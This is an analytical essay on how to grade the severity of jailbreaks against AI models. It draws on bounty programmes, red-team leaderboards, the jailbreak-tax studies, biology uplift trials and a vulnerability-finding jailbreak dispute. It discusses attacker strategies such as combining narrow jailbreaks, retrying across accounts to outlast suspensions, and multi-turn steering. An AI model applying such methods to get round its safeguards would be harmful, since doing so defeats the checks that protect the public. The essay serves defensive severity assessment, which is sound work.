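The 2024 test is a poor guide to what a usable product can withstand, because its classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude. The amount of effort participants put in is also uncertain. Anthropic reported "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimated range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours that the researchers based partly on participants' own accounts.

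Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version, which raised far fewer false alarms, in an eight-level demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. The Decoder (2025) reported that participants sent more than 300,000 messages over roughly 3,700 hours. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who passed all eight levels, only one of whom used a universal jailbreak. The other three evidently used more than one technique but got the same set of answers. For an attacker, a few narrow jailbreaks that together cover the bottleneck are as good as one universal jailbreak, although a grader who rates each technique separately would call them all narrow.

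Later bounties offered more money. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. By March 2026, it was offering up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that elicited answers to a set of harmful biological questions, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which Anthropic opened after the export-control dispute, pays nothing.

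In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published results for four successive classifier systems, tested with eight target questions. Participants found four universal jailbreaks on the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimate, and one on its successor, after 100 hours. They found none on the third, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort. About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak on the fourth, and only one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions. The fourth system also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. CNAS described this as the first time Anthropic's method had achieved zero universal jailbreaks, though the 2024 test had also found none on a much less usable system.

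Finding no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on the newest system is weak evidence that it is harder to break. Participants needed 695,000 attempts to find the four universal jailbreaks on the oldest system. If the newest were exactly as easy to break, 198,000 attempts would turn up about one on average, and none roughly a third of the time. This calculation is rough because attempts differ in quality, but it means the result is compatible with no improvement on universal jailbreaks. Even a large number of attempts can miss universal jailbreaks, as 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme did on the third system, where experts later found them.

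According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Davies had said in his talk that his team had jailbroken every model it had tested, although the time needed rose from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

For its leaderboard, FAR.AI tested four companies' models under the same conditions in July 2026. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. On each model, they ran 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen with expert guidance. They then estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

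| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert-guided attacks were universal 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though nobody had tailored them to either model. They were also more likely than random attacks to work in three or more domains. They produced no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3.

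FAR.AI's technical report gives $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that passes the threshold in at least one domain. The jailbreaks found by random search mostly worked in only one. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The announcement confuses universality within a domain with universality across domains.

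The zeros also need to be read with care, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which tend to be more powerful and more expensive. They found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours. On 3 August 2026, five days after FAR.AI announced its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the report did not come from a rival trying to discredit the leaderboard. The leaderboard does show large differences in how well companies defend against cheap, widely available attacks, and an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job.

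### One catastrophic answer

Suppose a technique works on only one dangerous request, and the answer describes an unknown flaw in software that runs on a large share of the world's servers. Judged by universality, this is about the least serious jailbreak possible, and the draft CJS scale gives its lowest mark for breadth to a technique that works on only a single vulnerability. Yet the attacker may need no other help from the model, in which case k is 1 in the formula and the chance of success is q.

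Anthropic's claim that a narrow jailbreak limits the attacker depends on how many answers the harm requires. The claim is reasonable for a weapons programme with many unfamiliar steps, but wrong when a competent criminal needs only to be told of a single flaw and can exploit it unaided. It can also be wrong for a weapons programme if the attacker is missing just one step. Anthropic partly concedes this in the CJS draft, which lets graders raise the level when one output is serious enough to require a response on its own, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Its example is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

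Attackers work on the request they need rather than choosing one at random, so a technique's narrowness doesn't make it unlikely to unlock the worst request. Bounty hunters who are paid by the number of questions answered have little reason to spend thirty hours on the hardest one, so a good record in such a programme is weaker evidence about determined attempts to extract a single answer.

Some jailbreaks, possibly including Amazon's, may also look narrow only because nobody has tried them on anything else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Amazon's case as evidence that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous. Their general point holds without this example, which is a poor one because the export-control order shows only how the government judged the risk.

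Universality misgrades these cases because it counts the requests a technique unlocks and ignores how much each answer helps an attacker. By that count, a technique that unlocked every insult a chatbot knows would outrank the one that exposed the server flaw. It would be better to grade a technique by the harmful projects it would allow someone to complete. The technique that exposed the server flaw would then rank higher, because the flaw is enough to complete at least one such project and the insults don't help complete any. For most other jailbreaks, the grade depends on what the attacker could already do without them.

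## Marginal uplift: what the unlocked content adds

Marginal uplift is how much a jailbreak raises an attacker's chance of carrying out a harmful project above the baseline, which is the chance the attacker would have with other available tools, information and AI models. If a criminal could break into a network 30% of the time with freely available tools and 45% of the time with a jailbroken model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. In the CJS draft, Anthropic calls the same idea capability gain and defines it as how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already at hand, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits.

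An estimate of an attacker's chance of success has to specify a deadline. An expert who would finish an attack in six months without help and in one month with it gains nothing if the deadline is a year away, but a great deal if the target will fix its systems in two months. Speeding up experts therefore counts as uplift if the grader sets a period in which the attack has to succeed.

Published studies often report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, which can mislead. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% doubles it but adds only one success per hundred attempts. Raising it from 40% to 60% multiplies it by 1.5 but adds twenty. Harm depends on the number of added successes, so the difference is the better guide to severity.

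### Which baseline, and which attacker

The uplift depends on what the grader assumes the attacker would use without the jailbreak. The table gives invented numbers for one jailbreak that lets a novice succeed 20% of the time and an expert 70%. An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter.

| Baseline | Novice's chance without the jailbreak | Novice's uplift | Expert's chance without the jailbreak | Expert's uplift |
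|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 18 points | 45% | 25 points |
| Open-weight model without safeguards | 9% | 11 points | 60% | 10 points |
| Other companies' public models | 12% | 8 points | 66% | 4 points |

The expert gains more from the jailbreak than the novice when the baseline is web search, but the novice gains twice as much as the expert when the baseline is other public models. Two graders could agree on everything the jailbroken model did and still report different uplifts, one of 25 points and the other of 4.

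Attackers can pick whichever alternative works best, so the right baseline is the best one within their reach. Some alternatives are harder to reach than others because other companies' models have safeguards too. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that almost any attacker could get help from the first model but many could not get it from the second. Open-weight models are more clearly within reach because an attacker can easily retrain them to stop refusing. In tests reported in *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), this kind of retraining largely preserved the accuracy of the model's answers.

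*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the baseline matters. The researchers gave biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some had the internet and several leading language models, and others had only the internet. The models helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology exercise, novices averaged 0.58 without the models and 0.53 with them, which the researchers treat as no real difference. For that exercise, they had given participants the published paper that described the method. They suspect that this left the models little to add, because participants could read about the method instead of searching for it. If their explanation is right, a single well-chosen document removed the uplift, but the result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out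 part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

Anthropic assumes different attackers in different domains. In the CJS draft, Anthropic reserves the top mark for output that reaches expert level or significantly speeds up experts, and asks whether a technique helps experts or only novices. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets the threshold of concern at significant help to people with a basic scientific or technical education. Both choices are defensible. Many skilled people already break into computers for money, so help that only a beginner needs mostly duplicates skills that attackers already have. Very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to, so the main danger is that their number grows.

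A cyber jailbreak that helps only novices can matter. If it raises the success rate of 10,000 novices by one percentage point, it adds about 100 successful attacks. A jailbreak that raises the success rate of 50 experts by 20 points adds about ten. The experts' attacks would probably be worse, though perhaps not ten times worse. To decide which jailbreak deserves the higher grade, graders need to know who the attackers are and roughly how many there are, as well as the uplift.

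### Testing Amazon's finding against weaker models

The clearest applied test of uplift came from the dispute over Fable 5. After Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write one exploit demonstration, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same. It reported that many of them, including three it named, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including eight it named, could produce the same demonstration.

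| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
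| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |

If the results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report provided close to zero uplift. The evidence is stronger for the demonstration, because even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, reproduced it. It is weaker for the vulnerabilities, because the claim is only that "many" models succeeded, so some may have failed.

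Anthropic ran this test itself, when its flagship product was off the market and a finding of zero uplift was the best argument for bringing it back. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) points out that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its incentives were less simple than a rival's would have been. Customers can use all eight models, so anyone with Amazon's report could easily repeat the test, but few outsiders have seen the report.

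Anthropic's account also leaves out the number of attempts, which matters because uplift depends on how often a model succeeds. If Fable 5 found a flaw in nine attempts out of ten and a weaker model in one out of ten, both could find it, but an attacker searching thousands of files would find far more flaws with Fable 5. The account doesn't specify how much help the weaker models received either. Finding a flaw in a short piece of code already known to be faulty is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

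Five of the eight models are Anthropic's. An attacker could use them as alternatives today, but they are an odd baseline for a decision about Anthropic's safeguards because the company could tighten the safeguards on all five. Kimi K2.7 is a more useful comparison because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of other Kimi models, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

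The test also doesn't show whether Amazon's rewording would work on flaws that weaker models miss. This is the important question under Anthropic's own rules, because its description of Fable 5's safeguards classes finding vulnerabilities as high risk if other widely available models cannot easily find them, and as low risk if other models or tools already can. The same request can therefore fall into either category depending on how well hidden the flaw is, which a classifier can't always determine in advance from the request.

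### Wrong answers and the skill to spot them

Some jailbreaks make many of the model's answers wrong, so their uplift depends on whether the attacker can spot the errors. Suppose 30% of the answers are right and a project has five steps that each need a right answer. An attacker who can't recognise wrong answers, and acts on the first answer at each step, completes the project about 0.2% of the time. An attacker who can recognise them, and asks up to five times at each step, completes it about 40% of the time. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a model that doesn't know the answer will be wrong every time. The same jailbreak helps the second attacker far more, even though that attacker already has the expertise the first one wanted from the model.

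The CJS draft gives a lower mark for capability gain to a technique that produces many outputs of which only some work. Anthropic explains that the attacker still has to supply the judgement the output was meant to replace. The size of this penalty should depend on the domain. A novice can often test an exploit by running it and learn within seconds that it fails. Someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may learn after two weeks that it failed and still not know which step was wrong.

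Measuring accuracy on dangerous questions is difficult because few people can grade the answers, and those who can are reluctant to publish the answer key. Nikolić and colleagues got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, and then applied eight jailbreaks. They define the jailbreak tax as

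tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions that the jailbreak got it to answer. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from the technique's success in getting them.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The middle-sized Llama model normally solved about 94% of the school mathematics problems it was given. When a second AI model kept rewriting the request to get past its refusals, it solved only roughly 8%, a loss of 91% of its accuracy. Retraining the model or filling the prompt with example answers reduced its accuracy only slightly. To test real safeguards, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to mention weapons or drugs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused. Some techniques got past the refusals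 more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

In tests, how often a technique got an answer had no clear relationship to how often the answer was right. The example-filled prompt got the Llama model to answer fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, but the answers were about as good as usual. Counting refusals avoided is therefore a poor way to estimate uplift and can rank two techniques in the wrong order.

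In 2025 it seemed possible that the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes, would protect against misuse even when safeguards failed. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for the largest Llama model as for the smallest. Anthropic, arguing that its safeguards for Claude were adequate, noted that even successful jailbreaks could substantially degrade a model's abilities. A year later, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at the same company advised against relying on this degradation. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with its reasoning set to maximum effort. The strongest attack, which was automated, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by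 about 2% and got past the classifiers at least 92% of the time on each of the three models that had them.

The two studies need not conflict. In the earlier one, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in some kind of code, and weaker models lost much of their accuracy because they couldn't decode the question. None of the eight techniques in the 2025 study used a code, so better decoding would have made no difference. Zhu and colleagues also tested much more capable models than the earlier study's Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

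Their result needs some qualification because multiple-choice questions are easier than a weapons project. The researchers also reported only the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, which is a fair model of a determined attacker but too favourable for a casual one. The tax was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, at about 22% on the hardest set and 12% on a set that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test in which the model worked through a task on its own, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current classifiers. But the study came from the developer, which had an interest in finding a large tax and found the opposite.

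For uplift, the accuracy a model loses to a jailbreak matters less than whether it still outperforms the alternatives. At maximum effort, jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five question sets and came within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5 on four of them. An attacker limited to models of Sonnet 4.5's quality would have gained from the jailbreak despite the lost accuracy.

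### Graders that score the content

Several graders try to score what a jailbroken answer contains instead of whether the model complied. According to Zhu and colleagues, StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and a later method scores how actionable and informative it is. Such graders can distinguish a recipe from a vague paragraph on the same subject, but they are worse at distinguishing a correct recipe from a wrong one, since a wrong recipe can also be specific and convincing. Nikolić and colleagues observe that even human graders often lack the expertise to judge whether a harmful answer would work.

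In its bounty tests, Anthropic compares each jailbroken answer with a list of details that an unguarded model gives repeatedly, such as a temperature or a type of procedure. The answer earns a point for each listed detail it contains. In the eight-level public challenge of February 2025, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points per question and the unguarded model averaged 7.0, based on the scores Anthropic published for each question. The jailbreak scores mostly reflect where participants stopped, because they moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, which averaged 4.4. Anthropic instead interprets the gap as a sign that jailbreaks lose detail. On one of the eight questions, the jailbreaks outscored the unguarded model by 4.8 to 4.4.

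This method rewards agreement with the unguarded model, so a jailbroken answer loses no marks for repeating that model's errors. It also ignores the baseline, so an answer containing only standard textbook material can get full marks even though it provides no uplift over the textbook. Content graders therefore estimate, at best, the attacker's chance of success with the jailbreak, which is the first term in the definition of uplift. Estimating the second term, the chance of success without the jailbreak, requires someone to attempt the task without it.

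### Trials with and without the model

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind with a real jailbreak. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that automatically applied an expert-written jailbreak. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans using a fixed list of criteria.

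The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak got the model to answer virology questions, but the answers didn't help people write better plans. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak seriously degraded the model, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same. Later results on the jailbreak tax justified this warning.

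With eight people in a group, the study could easily have missed a modest uplift, so "no significant difference" is much weaker than evidence of zero uplift. Technical problems at the start disrupted the jailbreak group, and Anthropic gave it an extra day to compensate. It isn't clear whether the disruption and the extra day together raised or lowered the measured uplift. The design is still the right one for grading jailbreaks, because the internet-only group provides the baseline and the group with the unguarded model shows how much uplift a jailbreak could unlock.

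The largest trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off and no jailbreak was used, so the results roughly estimate the most that a perfect jailbreak of those models could have added for such people. From June to August 2025, the participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

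The main measure was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but chance could easily account for a difference of one person. The AI models appeared to help with growing cells, which 68.8% managed with them and 55.3% without, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

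These results don't rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the main measure, the data are compatible with models raising the success rate 2.62-fold, from 6.6% to about 17%. That would be 11 extra successes for every hundred people who tried, which would be alarming in a weapons programme. People with models also got further on average, and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

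Some of the participants' difficulties fit the argument about wrong answers. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people using them ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or think of the next question. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

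Zhang and colleagues found far larger effects on digital tasks. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high and an uplift of about 12 points. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of success rates. Novices with models also beat experts working without them on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

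| Trial | People | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 24 novices | Write a plan for acquiring a virus | Internet, jailbroken model, unguarded model | Jailbroken model no better than internet, unguarded model better than both |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet, or internet and models without classifiers | 6.6% against 5.2% completed the central tasks |
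| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Digital biology problems | Internet, or internet and several public models | About 5% against 17% accuracy |

The contrast suggests that written tests overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory, at least for beginners. Graders should therefore discount an impressive written plan from a jailbroken model if the attacker would still have to carry it out by hand. The discount should be smaller for cyberattacks, where the output is often the attack itself. It may also shrink over time. The newest model in the laboratory trial came out in August 2025, and the researchers caution against treating their results as a worst case.

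Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of trouble with the safeguards on the public models they used. If ordinary users already get most of the available help on such questions, jailbreaking those models adds little for them. The uplift that matters would come from the narrower set of questions that the classifiers block.

### When the baseline improves

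Suppose a jailbreak of the best available model gives a novice a 10% chance of success today, against 2% with a free open-weight model. Two years later, a jailbreak of the best model gives a 25% chance and the free model 20%. The uplift has fallen from eight points to five, so the jailbreak gets a lower grade, even though a novice using the free model is now ten times as likely to succeed. Anthropic accepts that grades will change in this way, and gives the example of a flaw that was a serious discovery in 2021 but is detected by every scanner today.

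Fixing the baseline at an earlier date keeps a jailbreak's grade from declining as free models improve. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic counts as harm whatever AI adds to a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. But the grade then stops being useful for deciding what to fix, because patching a hosted model does nothing about an equally good free one. A developer choosing which of ten jailbreaks to patch first therefore needs the current baseline, while the fixed baseline is much better for a government deciding whether to expand vaccine stockpiles, which needs to know how capable attackers have become in total.

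A current baseline also lets each company use the others' vulnerable models as an excuse. If three companies have equally capable models that are open to the same jailbreak, each can truthfully report that its own jailbreak adds no uplift, because the attacker could use the other two models. Patching one model changes nothing for the attacker, but patching all three removes the capability, so the combined uplift of the three jailbreaks is large even though each one's is zero.

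One remedy is to include in the baseline only what nobody can withdraw, such as downloaded models, published documents and ordinary software tools. Hosted models would be excluded whenever their developers could fix the problem jointly. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 would then count in Anthropic's favour if that model's weights are public, but the comparison with Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 would not count. However, the rule would raise the grade of a jailbreak whose equivalents on other models are likely to stay open for months, and a developer that rushed to fix it would inconvenience its users for very little added safety.

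### Small uplifts that add up

If a project has ten steps and an attacker has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing the project is about 11%. A jailbreak that raises one step to 90% increases that chance to about 12%, an uplift of 1.3 points, which a grader would reasonably call minor. Ten such jailbreaks, one for each step, raise it to about 35%, an uplift of 24 points. Adding the ten separate uplifts would give only about 13 points, because each improvement is worth more when the other steps are also more likely to succeed.

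Graders assess reports one at a time, so they can easily miss the risk from combining findings. Under the CJS draft, they can raise the grade when a finding links with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse. That works only if the grader knows about the other findings, which may be in another company's files. An attacker can take one step from each of several models, and the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study routinely compared answers across models.

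A small uplift can also add up across people. A technique that makes fraud messages slightly more convincing might raise a criminal's success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. No trial of the size described above could detect that change, but over ten million messages it would produce 10,000 more victims. Trials with a few dozen participants are therefore nearly useless for harms that depend on volume, though they are suited to harms that need only one success.

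### When the output is the harm

Uplift measures how much a model's answer helps someone commit a later harmful act, but some outputs are harmful in themselves. If someone uses a jailbreak to make a sexual image of a real child, the image wrongs that child as soon as it exists, and spreading it makes the wrong worse. If another image generator could have produced a similar picture, the uplift is zero by the usual measure, even though the child is wronged just as much.

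Encouragement of suicide fails the test for a different reason. The person at risk is usually the user, who may have got around the safeguards without thinking of it as an attack, and the model is not supplying expertise the user needs for a project. It would still make sense to ask how much the conversation raised the person's risk of death, compared with a conversation in which the model responded well. The existence of similar encouragement on some internet forum is hardly relevant, since this person was talking to the model.

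The CJS draft gives a jailbreak the lowest score if it adds no capability. That rule is reasonable there because the draft covers only cyberattacks, so these cases don't arise. In a general scale for jailbreaks, the same rule would rate a technique for producing abuse images as informational whenever another tool could produce them. A general scale therefore needs a separate way to score harms that lie in the output itself, based on how bad the output is, whether it involves an identifiable person, and how much of it one technique can produce. Swearing would also be scored this way, since any harm it does is in the output, and it would get the lowest rating.

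## Reliability, skill and discoverability

Universality and uplift describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker who can use it. How soon it does damage depends on three other properties. Reliability is the share of attempts in which the jailbreak yields the harmful output. Skill is what the attacker must know, both about steering AI models and about the harmful task. Discoverability is how easily the attacker can find or obtain the technique.

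A jailbreak's reliability, the skill it requires and how easily people can find it may vary separately. A prompt on social media that works once in fifty tries is easy to find and takes no skill, but it is unreliable. Another technique may work every time but be known only to one team of specialists. When Anthropic first proposed its criteria in June 2026, it put skilled prompting and repeated attempts into a single criterion, ease of weaponization, so needing either one lowers the score. A developer deciding how to respond needs to know which one applies, because watching for failed attempts can stop a jailbreak that needs many retries but does little against a skilled user who succeeds at once.

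### Retries and suspensions

Suppose a jailbreak works 2% of the time. An attacker who tries it 200 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, because the probability that every attempt fails is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If nothing limits the number of attempts, a 2% success rate is nearly as good as 100% for someone who needs a single answer.

Now suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 5% chance that the developer suspends the account. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.02, loses the account with probability 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, and otherwise tries again. The chance of success before suspension is therefore

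0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049) = 0.02 / 0.069 ≈ 29%

The attacker gets about 14 attempts on average, far fewer than 200. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure leads to suspension with probability b, the chance of success before suspension is p / (p + (1 − p)b). The table shows how much this chance depends on b.

| Success rate per attempt | 1% chance of suspension per failure | 5% chance | 50% chance |
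|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 33% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A jailbreak that works 2% of the time and whose failures look innocent (67%) is a better tool than one that works 20% of the time but whose failures look alarming (33%). Graders therefore can't judge reliability without knowing what monitoring the attacker faces. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer faces none and can retry indefinitely.

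The same arithmetic applies to fixes, such as the new classifier that Anthropic said blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. If the remaining 1% were random, an unmonitored attacker making 200 attempts would have about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. With a 5% chance of suspension after each failure, that would fall to 17%. Anthropic adds that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which, if true, would matter more than either probability.

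### What the calculation assumes

The 29% figure holds if the attacker has one account, needs one answer, and makes independent attempts. If the project needs three answers from the same account, the chance falls to about 2%. If the attacker has five accounts and needs only one answer, it rises to about 82%. On average, this attacker loses between two and three accounts for each success, so the difficulty of opening a new account matters a lot.

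*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for developers to measure that difficulty. Testers trying to break a model keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. If a replacement account took eight hours to obtain, replacing banned accounts would add about 20 hours to the prompting time for each answer obtained with the 2% jailbreak.

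This approach replaces the success rate with a curve showing how many harmful requests a tester fulfils in a given time. The curve is more informative because it accounts for retries and suspensions, but producing it takes a team of testers, and a developer who has just received a jailbreak report may have only a success rate.

Real suspensions also don't follow a fixed 5% chance. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. If the developer instead suspended every account at exactly its twentieth failure, which is the average under the 5% rule, the attacker's chance would be 33% rather than 29%, so the exact form of the rule makes little difference here. The threat of being reported might matter more, since it could deter some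 people from trying.

The weakest assumption is that repeated attempts are independent. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. That could mean that every prompt works about one time in 23. It could also mean that 440 prompts work every time and the other 9,560 never do, in which case retrying a bad prompt is useless and an attacker who copies a good one needs only one attempt. The truth is probably in between because, as Microsoft notes in the same article, a prompt that fails once may produce a different result when someone repeats or changes it. Graders can find out by running each prompt many times, unchanged, because a success rate averaged over different prompts can't distinguish these cases.

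Each attempt can also become more likely to succeed as attempts accumulate. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker that measures how often models fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised the most vulnerable model 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, each would have succeeded about 17% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. If so, a rate measured on first attempts understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

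Graders also have to agree on what counts as one attempt. Microsoft has described a technique that leads a model towards a forbidden subject through harmless-looking questions and can succeed in fewer than ten exchanges. If it always succeeded on the tenth message, its success rate would be 100% per conversation but 10% per message.

### Skill with models and skill in the task

In the CJS draft, Anthropic considers expertise in cyberattacks under capability gain and expertise in using language models under ease of weaponization.

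Suppose anyone can paste a certain sentence into a model and get a terse analysis of a subtle memory flaw in an operating system. This takes no prompting skill, but only someone who has written exploits for years could turn the analysis into an attack. Suppose another technique produces finished ransomware that a beginner can run, but requires somebody to spend days coordinating several AI agents and steering the model back whenever it starts to refuse. That technique takes a great deal of prompting skill and almost no knowledge of hacking.

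Both jailbreaks could get the top mark for capability gain, since one greatly speeds up experts and the other produces expert-level output. The draft would separate them by ease of weaponization, and rate the pasted sentence as easier to weaponize. But the sentence is useful only to the few people who understand the analysis, and the draft barely counts task expertise as a barrier, mainly through a penalty for outputs that an attacker needs expertise to check.

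The draft is also unclear about work done after the model has answered. Anthropic defines ease of weaponization as the effort and skill needed to go from knowing the technique to having a working attack, which would include everything the attacker does by hand. But it also says this criterion measures expertise with language models, which would leave out most of that work. In Amazon's case, rewording the request took little prompting skill, but by Moussouris's account the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts. Those steps lower the score only under the definition.

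In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It has a similar criterion, ease of deployment. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale runs from jailbreaks that knowledgeable people must steer to ones that a novice can use with little effort to carry out an automated attack. This combines the two kinds of skill in one measure. The example of the pasted sentence fits neither end, because it needs no steering but a novice couldn't carry out an attack with it.

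Prompting skill should be kept separate from expertise such as exploit writing because it is much easier to pass on. Someone can share a working prompt in a message or build prompting skill into software, but can't pass on years of experience in writing exploits that way. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, reports that FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks ran without human steering. On Grok 4.5, expert guidance made each attempt about twelve times as productive, but somebody without it could still succeed by running the software longer, at least against a poorly defended model. Building the software took skill, but it only had to be built once.

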